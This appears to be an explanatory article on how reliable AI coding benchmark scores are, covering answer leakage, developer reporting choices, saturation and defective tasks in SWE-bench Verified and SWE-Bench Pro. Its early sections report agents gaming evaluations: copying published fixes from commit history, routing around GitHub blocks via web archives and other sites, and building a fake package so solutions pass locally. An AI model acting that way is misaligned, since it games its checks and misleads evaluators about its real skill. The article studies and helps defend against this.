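Reinforcement learning can teach a model to look for published answers, because the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior led to a pass. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) describes how the SWE-Bench Pro score of a model in training at the AI company Poolside jumped 20% over a weekend to about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard. The team became suspicious because scores on other benchmarks hadn't jumped. The model had learned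 to find the fixes in the repositories' commit history.

A short instruction can have a similar effect. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports that two Qwen models told to inspect the project's history scored 17 and 21 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro than in containers without the later history. An engineer tuning a harness could easily add that instruction, see the score rise and think the agent had become better at investigating bugs.

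### Blocking the routes to the answer

Evaluators now restrict what agents can reach, but their restrictions differ. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, describes its restrictions in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The table compares them with three other sets.

| Evaluator | History available to the agent | Network while the agent works |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Up to the original issue | None |
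| CAIS | Starting version only | GitHub blocked |
| Cursor | Starting version only | Approved package sites only |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | No record of the fix | Connection to the model only |

Removing the whole history also removes older changes, which can help a programmer understand why the code looks the way it does. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) is harsher on agents whose access to the history can't be switched off. It counts a successful attempt as a failure if the agent used either of two common commands for viewing the history, even if the agent read only old changes.

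Blocking particular websites leaves others open. After Poolside blocked GitHub, its agents searched web archives, another code-hosting site and package sites, which may carry later releases of the project the agent is repairing. CAIS warns that its fixes may be incomplete. Luo and colleagues found that blocking one route to a solution could leave the same information available through another, so after each fix they have agents attempt the task again and check how the agents solved it.

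SWE-Bench Pro V2 blocks all network access except to the model, so it doesn't need a list of every bad website. When the network was open, 32 of 642 attempts by Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 of those attempts downloaded the project they were supposed to repair. Dan and colleagues also turn off web tools that run outside the container, since the container's network block doesn't affect them.

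Blocking all network access makes some tasks harder or impossible for reasons unrelated to coding. Liu and Han had to drop eight SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests call a public web service. Other tasks include links or images that an offline agent can't open. SWE-Bench Pro V2 turns the network back on for grading because 32 tasks need downloads at that stage.

Being offline can also lead agents to cheat in a different way. Some agents in the V2 tests couldn't download a software package, so they made a fake one that let their solutions pass in their own containers. Those solutions failed when the grader applied only the patch to a fresh copy of the project. Grading in a fresh container doesn't catch retrieved answers, because a copied fix works there as well as an original one.

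### Checking how the agent got its answer

Auditors can check the records of an agent's actions for retrieval of the published answer, but they first have to decide what counts. *CheatBench* (2026) counts any deliberate attempt to find an existing solution to the assigned issue, even if the attempt fails. It allows agents to read documentation, research facts and consult history from before the fix. Counting failed attempts gives a higher rate than counting only successful copying.

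CAISI has several AI models review each record and gives them the reference patch for comparison. It first used reviewers that flagged too much, then had people check the flags and refined the rules. Such reviews still contain errors. When Ludwig and colleagues checked one model's records, people and AI judges agreed 88% of the time on whether an agent had tried a shortcut and 82% on whether the shortcut had worked.

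Comparing the submitted patches with the reference patches is a much easier check. SWE-bench (2025) found that an average of 6.7% of patches submitted for SWE-bench Verified contained the reference fix word for word, ignoring comments. One submission had a rate of 78.7%, but its developers had apparently uploaded a file for the wrong set of tasks. Among the 500 tasks that counted, the rate was 3.2%. This check can't catch an agent that rewrites a copied fix, and a short patch can match the reference by coincidence.

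### The objection that real engineers use the web

Engineers use the web to search for error messages, read documentation and study other people's code, so a test without it is unrealistic and may understate how useful an agent would be at work. CAISI accepts that full internet access is sometimes the most realistic condition, although it now runs its own coding tests offline.

Research can also be hard to separate from copying. On a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task about rendering images, an agent found a similar program on its author's website and used it as inspiration. Adams and colleagues don't dismiss this as cheating, since recognising that a new problem resembles a solved one is an important engineering skill.

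An engineer with a new bug can't look up the fix, because nobody has written it yet. If a newer version already fixes the bug, copying that fix is often the right thing to do. A benchmark could test how well agents find existing fixes, but its score shouldn't be treated as a measure of skill at repairing new bugs.

*BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) has 500 tasks, many of which require knowledge from outside the project. In its web-search setup, agents can search, but a filter blocks the project they are working on and pages that reveal its solution. The researchers also keep the project's history from before the fix. When they encouraged GPT-5.4 in Codex to search, its average score rose from 48.5% to 56.7%. Its score rose from 41.7% to 61.1% on bugs that require scientific knowledge, but hardly changed on building a project from a written description.

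Web access seems to help models much less when there is no published fix to find. Ludwig and colleagues also tested their three models on DeepSWE, whose 113 tasks are original rather than taken from old pull requests. Network access raised scores by 1.5 to 4.4 points on DeepSWE, compared with 9.4 to 12.7 points on SWE-bench Multilingual. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, but much of the larger gain on SWE-bench Multilingual probably came from finding published fixes.

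## How developers choose and report their scores

An AI company that publishes a coding score usually chooses the benchmark, harness and effort setting, and often the figures for competing models. In the first week of September 2026, four companies published scores on the same benchmark, DeepSWE. The scores were close but didn't all come from the same setup, so ranking the models by them could mislead. Published scores aren't necessarily exaggerated, though. Epoch AI ran a science quiz on models from eight companies and found no significant differences from the published scores.

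### What a high score brings

According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), Meta was trying to keep pace with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all made major model announcements that week. When several models arrive at once, a table of scores is a quick way to show that a new one is competitive.

At launch, reporters often have little to go on besides the developer's own scores. On the day of an earlier release, Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, reported Meta's claim that the model beat Google's latest Gemini on coding and reasoning benchmarks. Independent results take longer and can be unreliable at first. Epoch AI found that companies that host open models made more errors with a newly released model than with an established one, and such errors lower the model's score.

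Scores also influence customers. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation, decides that the model can sort bug reports and fix the bugs, and reorganises a team around it. Benchmarks can affect funding for the whole field. Quanta Magazine describes how poor results on a US military speech-recognition benchmark in 1987 helped bring on a long slump in AI research, which a neural network's success on the ImageNet benchmark in 2012 helped end.

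Companies use scores internally to make decisions such as which training data to use, as they did for Gemma and Llama 3. Less is publicly known about how often managers set a particular score as a target.

### Choices before publication

A model can look stronger or weaker depending on which version of a benchmark its developer reports. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists the model at 90.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The same model scores 19.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has different and harder tasks. Meta's launch table also uses version 2.1, where Muse Spark 1.3 ties with GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8%. Sol scores 37.3% on version 4.0.

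A company may have both a good reason and a commercial reason to drop a benchmark. In its September system card, Anthropic reports 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.1 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra, from the same week, omits the benchmark. OpenAI had withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in July after finding many broken tasks, but the omission also let it avoid a comparison that Anthropic might have won.

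Companies can also choose among different published scores for a competitor. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Claude Opus 5 scores 75.4% in Anthropic's table, 70.2% in OpenAI's and 68.3% in Meta's. OpenAI explains that it used the official settings on a subset of tasks that work offline, while Anthropic had modified some tasks and their grading. The gap is larger on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, where Opus 5 scores 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's (Marie, 2026, *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*).

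### GPT-6 Astra's coding table

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model the best for software engineering to date. Astra leads in three of the six rows in that page's coding table. The first row, for Terminal-Bench 4.0, combines results from several evaluators. OpenAI doesn't state where each competing score came from, but most match figures published elsewhere.

| Model | Score | Likely source | Setup |
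|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | OpenAI's own run | Best result at any effort setting, harness not named |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | Anthropic's system card | Claude Code, maximum effort, 15 attempts per task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | Unclear | Anthropic reports 52.3%, and the public leaderboard had 51.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.5% | Public leaderboard | Claude Code, five attempts per task |
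| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | Public leaderboard | Codex, maximum effort |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.1% | Google's launch table | Not given by OpenAI |

Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points. Anthropic reports a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for its own scores. If Astra's score is equally uncertain, the lead is smaller than one standard error of the difference, so it could easily be due to chance.

Astra's lead also depends on which version of Anthropic's model OpenAI compared it with. Fable 5.1 has safeguards that block some tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%, three points higher than Astra. Fable is the fairer comparison for most customers, because only approved users can get Mythos. But OpenAI used Mythos scores in two other rows of its launch tables, and labelled them "Fable" with a footnote.

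OpenAI seems to have revised the Terminal-Bench row after the launch. Vellum's blog on AI models has a copy of the earlier row, with 57.7% for Astra, 52.3% for Opus 5 and 42.0% for Fable 5. The Opus 5 and Fable 5 scores in that copy match Anthropic's own results. OpenAI now lists higher scores for all three models, and the largest increase, 2.5 points, is for a competitor's model.

The two FrontierCode rows come from runs with different prompts. OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to avoid unrelated cleanup, follow the project's conventions and produce "clean, mergeable code", which closely matches FrontierCode's rule against changes outside the task. OpenAI says that it didn't optimise the prompt for the benchmark and that Codex users get a similar one. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 made fewer changes outside the task when told to be brief, but reported its scores without that instruction.

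With the extra instruction, Astra scored 64.5% on the larger set of FrontierCode tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 63.6% without one, so the 0.9-point difference could come entirely from that instruction. The older Fable 5 scored higher than both, at 64.9%. On the smaller, main set, Fable 5 and Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Astra.

Astra's biggest lead over a competing company's model is 6.1 points, on OpenAI's internal database migration tasks. It comes third in the table's last row, a coding index run by Artificial Analysis. A company that only wanted to flatter its model would probably have left out the rows where it trails, so the table is a more candid account of Astra's performance than the claim above it.

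### Four DeepSWE scores in one week

DeepSWE was the only coding benchmark for which all four companies published a score that week. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 67.4%. Marie warns that someone who looked only at these numbers might conclude that Meta had the best coding model and Anthropic was far behind.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol (73.0%) and Claude Opus 5 (74.0%). It has no figures for GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1. Astra came out later that week.

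Meta tested Muse Spark 1.3 with a setup close to that of the public DeepSWE leaderboard. According to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026), Meta ran the model at maximum effort in mini-swe-agent, the same harness the leaderboard uses, and took its competitors' scores from the leaderboard. But Muse Spark 1.3 wasn't on the leaderboard two days after its release, and Meta gave no margin of error. The model leads Opus 5 by 1.4 points, which is fewer than two of the benchmark's 113 tasks.

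Meta's coding score for Muse Spark 1.3 came from the maximum-effort setting, which customers couldn't yet use. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* reports that Meta was holding the setting back for more safety testing. The version customers could use tied with GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis' general index and was five points behind Fable 5.1.

Fable 5.1's low score is hard to interpret. Anthropic averaged five trials but didn't name the harness. Anthropic also says that some hidden tests rejected solutions for being more thorough than the task required, for instance by checking their inputs. In OpenAI's table, Fable 5.1 scores 2.5 points lower than the older Fable 5, but the two scores probably came from different setups, because Fable 5's 69.9% matches the 70% on the public leaderboard.

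### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

A company may also be able to choose which version of a model to submit. In April 2025 Meta advertised the high rank of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The ranked version was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and the released version later ranked much lower. The site's operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they updated their policies.

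Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by Singh and colleagues, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. The operators disputed parts of the paper and said that testing before release is useful to developers. Private testing is harmless if the company retests the version it releases and reports the new score. If it instead reports the top score from the original tests of 27 equally good versions, that score will on average be about two standard deviations too high.

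### Epoch AI's check of GPQA scores

The best direct evidence that companies report their scores honestly comes from Epoch AI, which compared its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, with the scores that eight companies published for one leading model each.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
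| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the developers' scores differs from Epoch AI's by a statistically significant amount. Mistral hadn't published a score, so its figure comes from another evaluator whose results it endorsed. The other seven scores average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, which could easily be chance. These results are good evidence against large exaggerations, but the test could detect an overstated score only if the overstatement was at least roughly 4 to 6 points.

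A multiple-choice quiz needs no harness, so a company has few choices to make about how to run it. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with one model, the scores ranged from 74% to 80%, about as much as they varied when the settings stayed the same. This result may not hold for coding agents, because their setups have many more parts.

Anthropic's own Terminal-Bench 4.0 score for Opus 5 closely matched the public leaderboard's, and its score for Fable 5 was 2.5 points lower. Both evaluators used Claude Code. This evidence covers only two models from one company, but it suggests that published coding scores can also be accurate when the setup is the same. The larger problem in the September tables is that readers compare accurate scores from different setups.

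### What private tests can and can't show

Developers use private or newly written tests partly because public ones may have leaked into training data. OpenAI gave this reason for adding a new version of ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The new version uses 20 flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%.

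The new test supports OpenAI's claim that Astra is better than Sol at this work, since Astra is still far ahead on recent flaws. OpenAI discloses that a limit on the number of turns lowered Sol's score, and that Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. But the drop from 100% to 39.0% doesn't show how much leaked information had helped on the original test, because the new flaws may be harder to exploit. OpenAI warns that some may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules.

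On OpenAI's database migration tasks, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored 50.3% and 57.8%, well above the 42.7% scored by OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, so the results don't look rigged in favour of its models. But outsiders can't check whether the tasks are sound, or how often engineers used them to choose between versions of Astra. If they did so often, OpenAI could have fitted Astra to this private test, just as it could to a public one.

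A company can also change its internal tests from one launch to the next. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April with a score of 73.1% on a benchmark called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", but gave no results for other companies' models and didn't describe how it had checked the tasks. That benchmark isn't in Astra's coding table. OpenAI may have had a good reason to replace it, but outsiders can't tell whether Astra did badly on it.

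### One harness for every model

A fixed harness stops a company from giving its own model better tools than its competitors get. According to Epoch AI, the DeepSWE leaderboard runs every model in mini-swe-agent on the full set of tasks four times. The SWE-bench site does something similar in its "Bash Only" view. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed a full new run there because the results didn't come from the companies themselves.

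But a fixed harness may suit one model better than another. Devstral-2, for example, solved far more tasks in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym. Even the software connection to the model can affect scores. Epoch AI cites a report by the company MiniMax that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a test with a simulated user, through MiniMax's own interface than through a standard one.

Adapting the harness to each model would reduce this problem, but it would also let evaluators tune each system to the test. Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to measure what current systems can do. Someone choosing a product needs the second kind of result.

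### Separating tools and cost from the score

Paired results with and without tools show how much of a score depends on them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Anthropic reports both:

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% |

Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 4.3 points without tools but by 1.4 with them. OpenAI's launch table lists only the scores with tools, so readers can't see that the lead is larger without them.

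Evaluators can't compare scores with and without tools on most coding benchmarks, because a coding agent needs tools to work. They can instead run the old and new models in both the old and new harnesses, which separates the gain from the model from the gain from the harness. Even then, a model trained with certain tools may do unusually badly without them.

Publishing the cost beside the score makes it harder to hide a large budget. On the June leaderboard in *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 70%, give or take 4 points, at an average cost of $21.63 per task. GPT-5.5 scored 67%, give or take 6 points, at $7.23 per task. Without the costs, readers would not know that Claude Fable 5 was about three times as expensive for a lead that could be due to chance.

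Prices are an imperfect measure of computing resources, however. Meta charges $1.25 per million input tokens for Muse Spark 1.3, but only $0.10 if the customer lets Meta use the data to improve its products, so the same run could look more than ten times cheaper. Reported costs also depend on which discounts evaluators count. Princeton's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard leaves out the discounts that companies give for text their servers have already processed, which can overstate the cost of long agent runs.

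### Disclosure rules and audit trails

Naming the model and harness together discourages readers from crediting the model with the whole result. Princeton's leaderboard lists the two in separate columns. Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to require more details, including the harness version, the task version and an exact identifier for the computing environment. They would also require at least one test that changes something other than the model and keeps everything else fixed.

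Some companies already disclose much of this. For its first Muse Spark model, Meta described the agent's two tools, said it averaged 15 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, and named three tasks whose faulty tests it had repaired. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.5 Flash states which results Google computed and which came from leaderboards. But disclosure is uneven. LLM Reference, a site that collects scores, notes that Anthropic's November system card again gave a DeepSWE score, 74.3% this time, without naming the harness.

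When developers disclose their setups, readers can see that two setups differ, but not how many points the difference is worth. A list of required details can also omit something important. Osmani repeats an unconfirmed suspicion among online commenters that one Terminal-Bench result came from a run with raised resource limits. Readers couldn't check this from the names of the model and harness alone. Osmani asks companies to publish their resource limits too.

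Ganhotra's proposal concerns the test itself, whereas these rules cover how a company ran it. Under the slogan "no leaderboard without an audit trail", Ganhotra wants every score to come with a record of how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated requirements the hidden tests impose, and what they did to prevent leaks. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, Ganhotra wants the company to publish a separate score for those as well. Internal benchmarks would have to meet the same standard.

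A second score that excluded faulty or leaked tasks would show readers how much those tasks matter. Other evaluators can't recalculate their scores from OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, because OpenAI published its overall findings but not its verdict on each task. Companies also disclose some doubts about their scores without resolving them. Ganhotra cites the GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 launches, in which the companies published SWE-Bench Pro scores with footnotes that mention signs of memorisation.

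For a private benchmark, outsiders would have to trust the company's own audit or have an independent reviewer inspect the tasks. Even a complete audit of FrontierCode's tasks wouldn't have revealed that Astra had an extra instruction that Fable 5.1 lacked. Readers know about this difference only because OpenAI disclosed it in a footnote.

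## What happens as scores approach the maximum

On a saturated benchmark, small gaps between the leading systems mean little. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the best system solves 638 of 642 tasks and the next best solves 636, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Faulty tests can also make scores level off well below 100%. In February 2026 OpenAI found serious defects in 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. These defects should have stopped models near 84% unless they could guess or remember what the tests required, but several models have since scored above 90%.

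### Why the curve flattens

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale of capability, using this formula for a model's expected score on one benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope *α* is steeper when the tasks are similar in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

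The formula gives an S-shaped curve, so the same improvement in capability adds fewer points near the top. An improvement that raises one model's score from 50% to 60% would raise another's from 90% to 93.1%, and a third's from 99% to 99.3%. Scores therefore rise more slowly near the maximum, even if models keep improving at a steady pace.

In Epoch AI's mathematics data, GPT-4 scored 92% on the school problems of GSM8K in March 2023, but only 1% on a set of practice problems for the AIME contest. GPT-5 later scored about 90% on those practice problems. GSM8K could show almost none of that improvement because GPT-4's score was already close to the maximum.

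### Two tasks apart at the top

Dan and colleagues published these results for SWE-Bench Pro V2. The last column covers the Hard split, the 51 tasks out of 642 that several models had failed.

| Model | Harness | All 642 tasks | 95% interval | Hard split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.4 to 99.8 | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 99.1% | 98.0 to 99.6 | 92.2% |
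| Kimi K3 | mini-swe-agent | 97.5% | 96.0 to 98.5 | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 96.9% | 95.2 to 98.0 | 90.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | mini-swe-agent | 95.6% | 93.8 to 97.0 | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 95.5% | 93.6 to 96.8 | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-swe-agent | 94.9% | 92.9 to 96.3 | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 93.2% | 91.4 to 94.9 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 92.4% | 90.1 to 94.2 | 86.3% |
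| Inkling | mini-swe-agent | 89.9% | 87.3 to 92.0 | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mini-swe-agent | 87.2% | 84.4 to 89.6 | 52.9% |

The intervals show roughly which true success rates fit each result. They are Wilson intervals, which work better near 100% than the usual "plus or minus two standard errors". The usual method would give a system that solved every task an interval of zero width, which would imply that it could never fail. The Wilson interval for Opus 5 extends 1.0 points below its score but only 0.4 above it.

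Opus 5 failed four tasks and Fable 5.1 failed six. This is very weak evidence of a real difference, although an advertisement could truthfully claim that Opus 5 fails a third less often. If the two systems failed entirely different tasks, Opus 5 solved six that Fable 5.1 failed, and Fable 5.1 solved four that Opus 5 failed. Two equally good systems would split those ten tasks at least that unevenly about 75% of the time.

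Another system would have to fail at least 10 to 13 tasks to differ significantly from Opus 5 at the usual 5% threshold, depending on how many of those tasks Opus 5 also failed. Any system that scores above about 98.5% is therefore statistically indistinguishable from it. Dan and colleagues conclude that small differences among the strongest systems "are not capability differences". It would be safer to conclude that this benchmark can't detect capability differences that small.

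### Solved tasks and broken tasks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated only if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that maximum, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated. A stagnated benchmark may become useful again when a new kind of model appears.

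A study of 60 language-model benchmarks found high or very high saturation in 29. Benchmarks with more tasks tended to be less saturated. Keeping the test private made no measurable difference to saturation, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

The saturation index is e^(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. It approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. On SWE-Bench Pro V2 the gap is 3.8 points, or 4.4 standard errors if all 642 tasks count, which gives an index of almost zero. By default, however, the index replaces the number of tasks with its square root, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate the comparison. V2 then scores 0.47, or "moderate". Its scores still distinguish the first model from the fifth, though not from the second.

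The index also treats the best score so far as the maximum, so it can't distinguish a benchmark that models have mastered from one whose remaining tasks are broken. If the remaining tasks are broken, further gains may come from lucky guesses or knowledge of the hidden tests.

Time limits can hold scores down too. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its score rose to 92.1% when Anthropic used repaired tasks and raised the time limit to four hours, about four times the usual. GPT-5.4's score rose from 68.3% to 75.3% under the same changes. Because Anthropic changed the tasks and the time limit together, these results don't show how much each contributed.

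### The defective tasks in SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found.

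They found serious defects in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required a particular implementation and so rejected other correct solutions. In 26, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. The other 7 had a mixture of problems. All 82 had passed OpenAI's human screening in 2024.

One of the 82 comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its companion program pyreverse draws diagrams of a project's classes, and a user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The hidden tests begin by importing `get_annotation`, a function created by the developer who fixed the issue. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a model could make the diagrams show type hints perfectly and still fail with an import error before any test ran.

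If all 82 tasks are impossible without inside knowledge, a model that solves everything else scores 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. In that case, the best models, at 80.9%, had almost reached the limit, which would explain the slowdown. The calculation assumes that the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't audit are sound, which is reasonable for this purpose because o3 had solved them consistently.

### How Claude Opus 5.5 got past 84%

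In Liu and Han's runs without internet access, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 458 of the 492 tasks that could run offline, or 93%. It solved 36 of the 45 hardest tasks and 422 of the other 447. OpenAI considered 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks defective. Even if the model solved all 418 sound tasks, it must have passed at least 40 of those 82. Anthropic reports 96.0% for Claude Opus 5 on all 500 tasks, which implies that it passed at least 62 of the 82.

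Memorization is one possible explanation. A model that has memorized the Pylint fix will name its function `get_annotation`, and several models could reproduce details of such fixes when OpenAI prompted them.

Anthropic checked whether Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, had memorized solutions. An AI auditor compared each patch with the reference patch and estimated the probability that the model had memorized it, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed every task on which any of the compared models appeared to have memorized the patch, and recalculated the scores. At its reference setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks on each of three SWE-bench benchmarks and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Before the removal, that lead was 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified.

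This is good evidence that memorisation doesn't explain most of the lead, but it doesn't rule out memorisation of the defective tasks. When Anthropic put the suspicious tasks back, the older models' scores fell, while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic accepts that this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder ones.

Good guesses may also have helped. OpenAI says some models might think to create a function called `get_annotation`. A strong model that follows a project's naming habits could sometimes match the hidden tests without having seen the fix. But guesses often fail. Dan and colleagues looked at 27 SWE-Bench Pro tasks whose instructions they later repaired. Before the repair, four setups using Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 had all failed 18 of them.

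The audit may also have overstated how many tasks were impossible. OpenAI described the tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and its selection rule allowed tasks that o3 had solved in some of its 64 runs. A task can have an unfair test that many correct solutions happen to pass.

All three explanations probably contribute, but the scores alone don't show how much each matters. OpenAI hasn't published its verdict on each task, so other researchers can't check which of the 82 a model solved or whether its patches contain names that nothing in the task would suggest. The last 10 to 15 points on SWE-bench Verified are therefore weak evidence about programming skill.

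An unknown ceiling also makes it risky to calculate other quantities from a score. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos system card preview* had a method for converting SWE-bench scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The rise from 80.8% to 93.9% increased the estimate from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. The commenter had never published the method because, without a known ceiling, the results "could really be anything".

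### Tests that reject correct work and accept incomplete work

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement in February 2026. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, after a similar audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests before a researcher made the final decision, and 200 tasks were found to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%).

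Some of these defects make a benchmark too easy. The engineers most often cited weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass. They flagged weak tests in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI-assisted review flagged them in 4.1%.

An independent audit had found both kinds of fault the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes the audit, which reviewed 100 randomly chosen tasks with help from Claude. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, is to let people register with an invitation and no email address. The tests supply an email address every time, so they never check the main feature.

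Another task comes from flipt, a program that lets developers switch features on and off. The agent has to add an "is not one of" rule. The value 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the rule should return true, but the test passes only if it returns false. An agent that follows the instructions therefore fails the task. The project's developers had first written the rule as a copy of "is one of", and the benchmark used the tests from before they corrected it.

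Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, found in its own audit that SWE-Bench Pro's grader rejected 25% of correct solutions and accepted 8% of incorrect ones. If those rates applied to every system, one that wrote correct solutions to a share *q* of the tasks would score

0.75*q* + 0.08(1 − *q*) = 0.08 + 0.67*q*.

A perfect system would score 75%, and a true gap of 10 points between two systems would be measured as 6.7. OpenAI's figures suggest a similar ceiling. If weak tests account for 9.4 of the 34.1 points, about 25% of the tasks have faults that tend to reject correct solutions.

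But the best score had already reached 80.3%, so these faults can't have stopped the strongest systems every time. Those systems may have guessed some of the missing requirements. They may also have found published fixes, which was easy on the first version of this benchmark.

### Repairing 480 tasks

SWE-Bench Pro V2 is the most thorough attempt so far to remove these faults. Dan and colleagues put its tasks through several rounds of automated and human review. In the last round of audits, one AI agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference patch. A separate AI judge read the failed attempts of four agent setups and decided whether the agent or the task had caused each failure. This second check caught 39 faulty tasks that the first had missed, because some faults only show up when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

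The two checks flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing them, and the team repaired 68, left 43 unchanged and removed 89. A final review of the whole benchmark led to changes in 340 more tasks. In all, Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. The table counts each one under its main problem.

| Main problem | Repaired | Removed | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
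| Tests require something the instructions don't mention | 119 | 22 | Correct work fails |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct work fails |
| Instructions give away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 | The task is too easy |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Incomplete work passes |
| Faulty grading software or container | 228 | 19 | The grade doesn't depend on the solution |
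| No confirmed defect | 15 | 6 | None |

The total of 480 makes the original benchmark look worse than it was. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only individual change was to grading files, often so that the grader ran the relevant tests instead of a project's entire test suite. The first four rows, which are more comparable with OpenAI's audit, add up to 212 tasks, or 29% of the benchmark. That is close to OpenAI's estimate of 30%, although the two teams may not have picked the same tasks.

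The engineers never changed a hidden test to match the instructions. If a test checked for reasonable behaviour that the instructions left out, they added that behaviour to the instructions without explaining how to program it. If a test was wrong or too weak, they usually removed the task.

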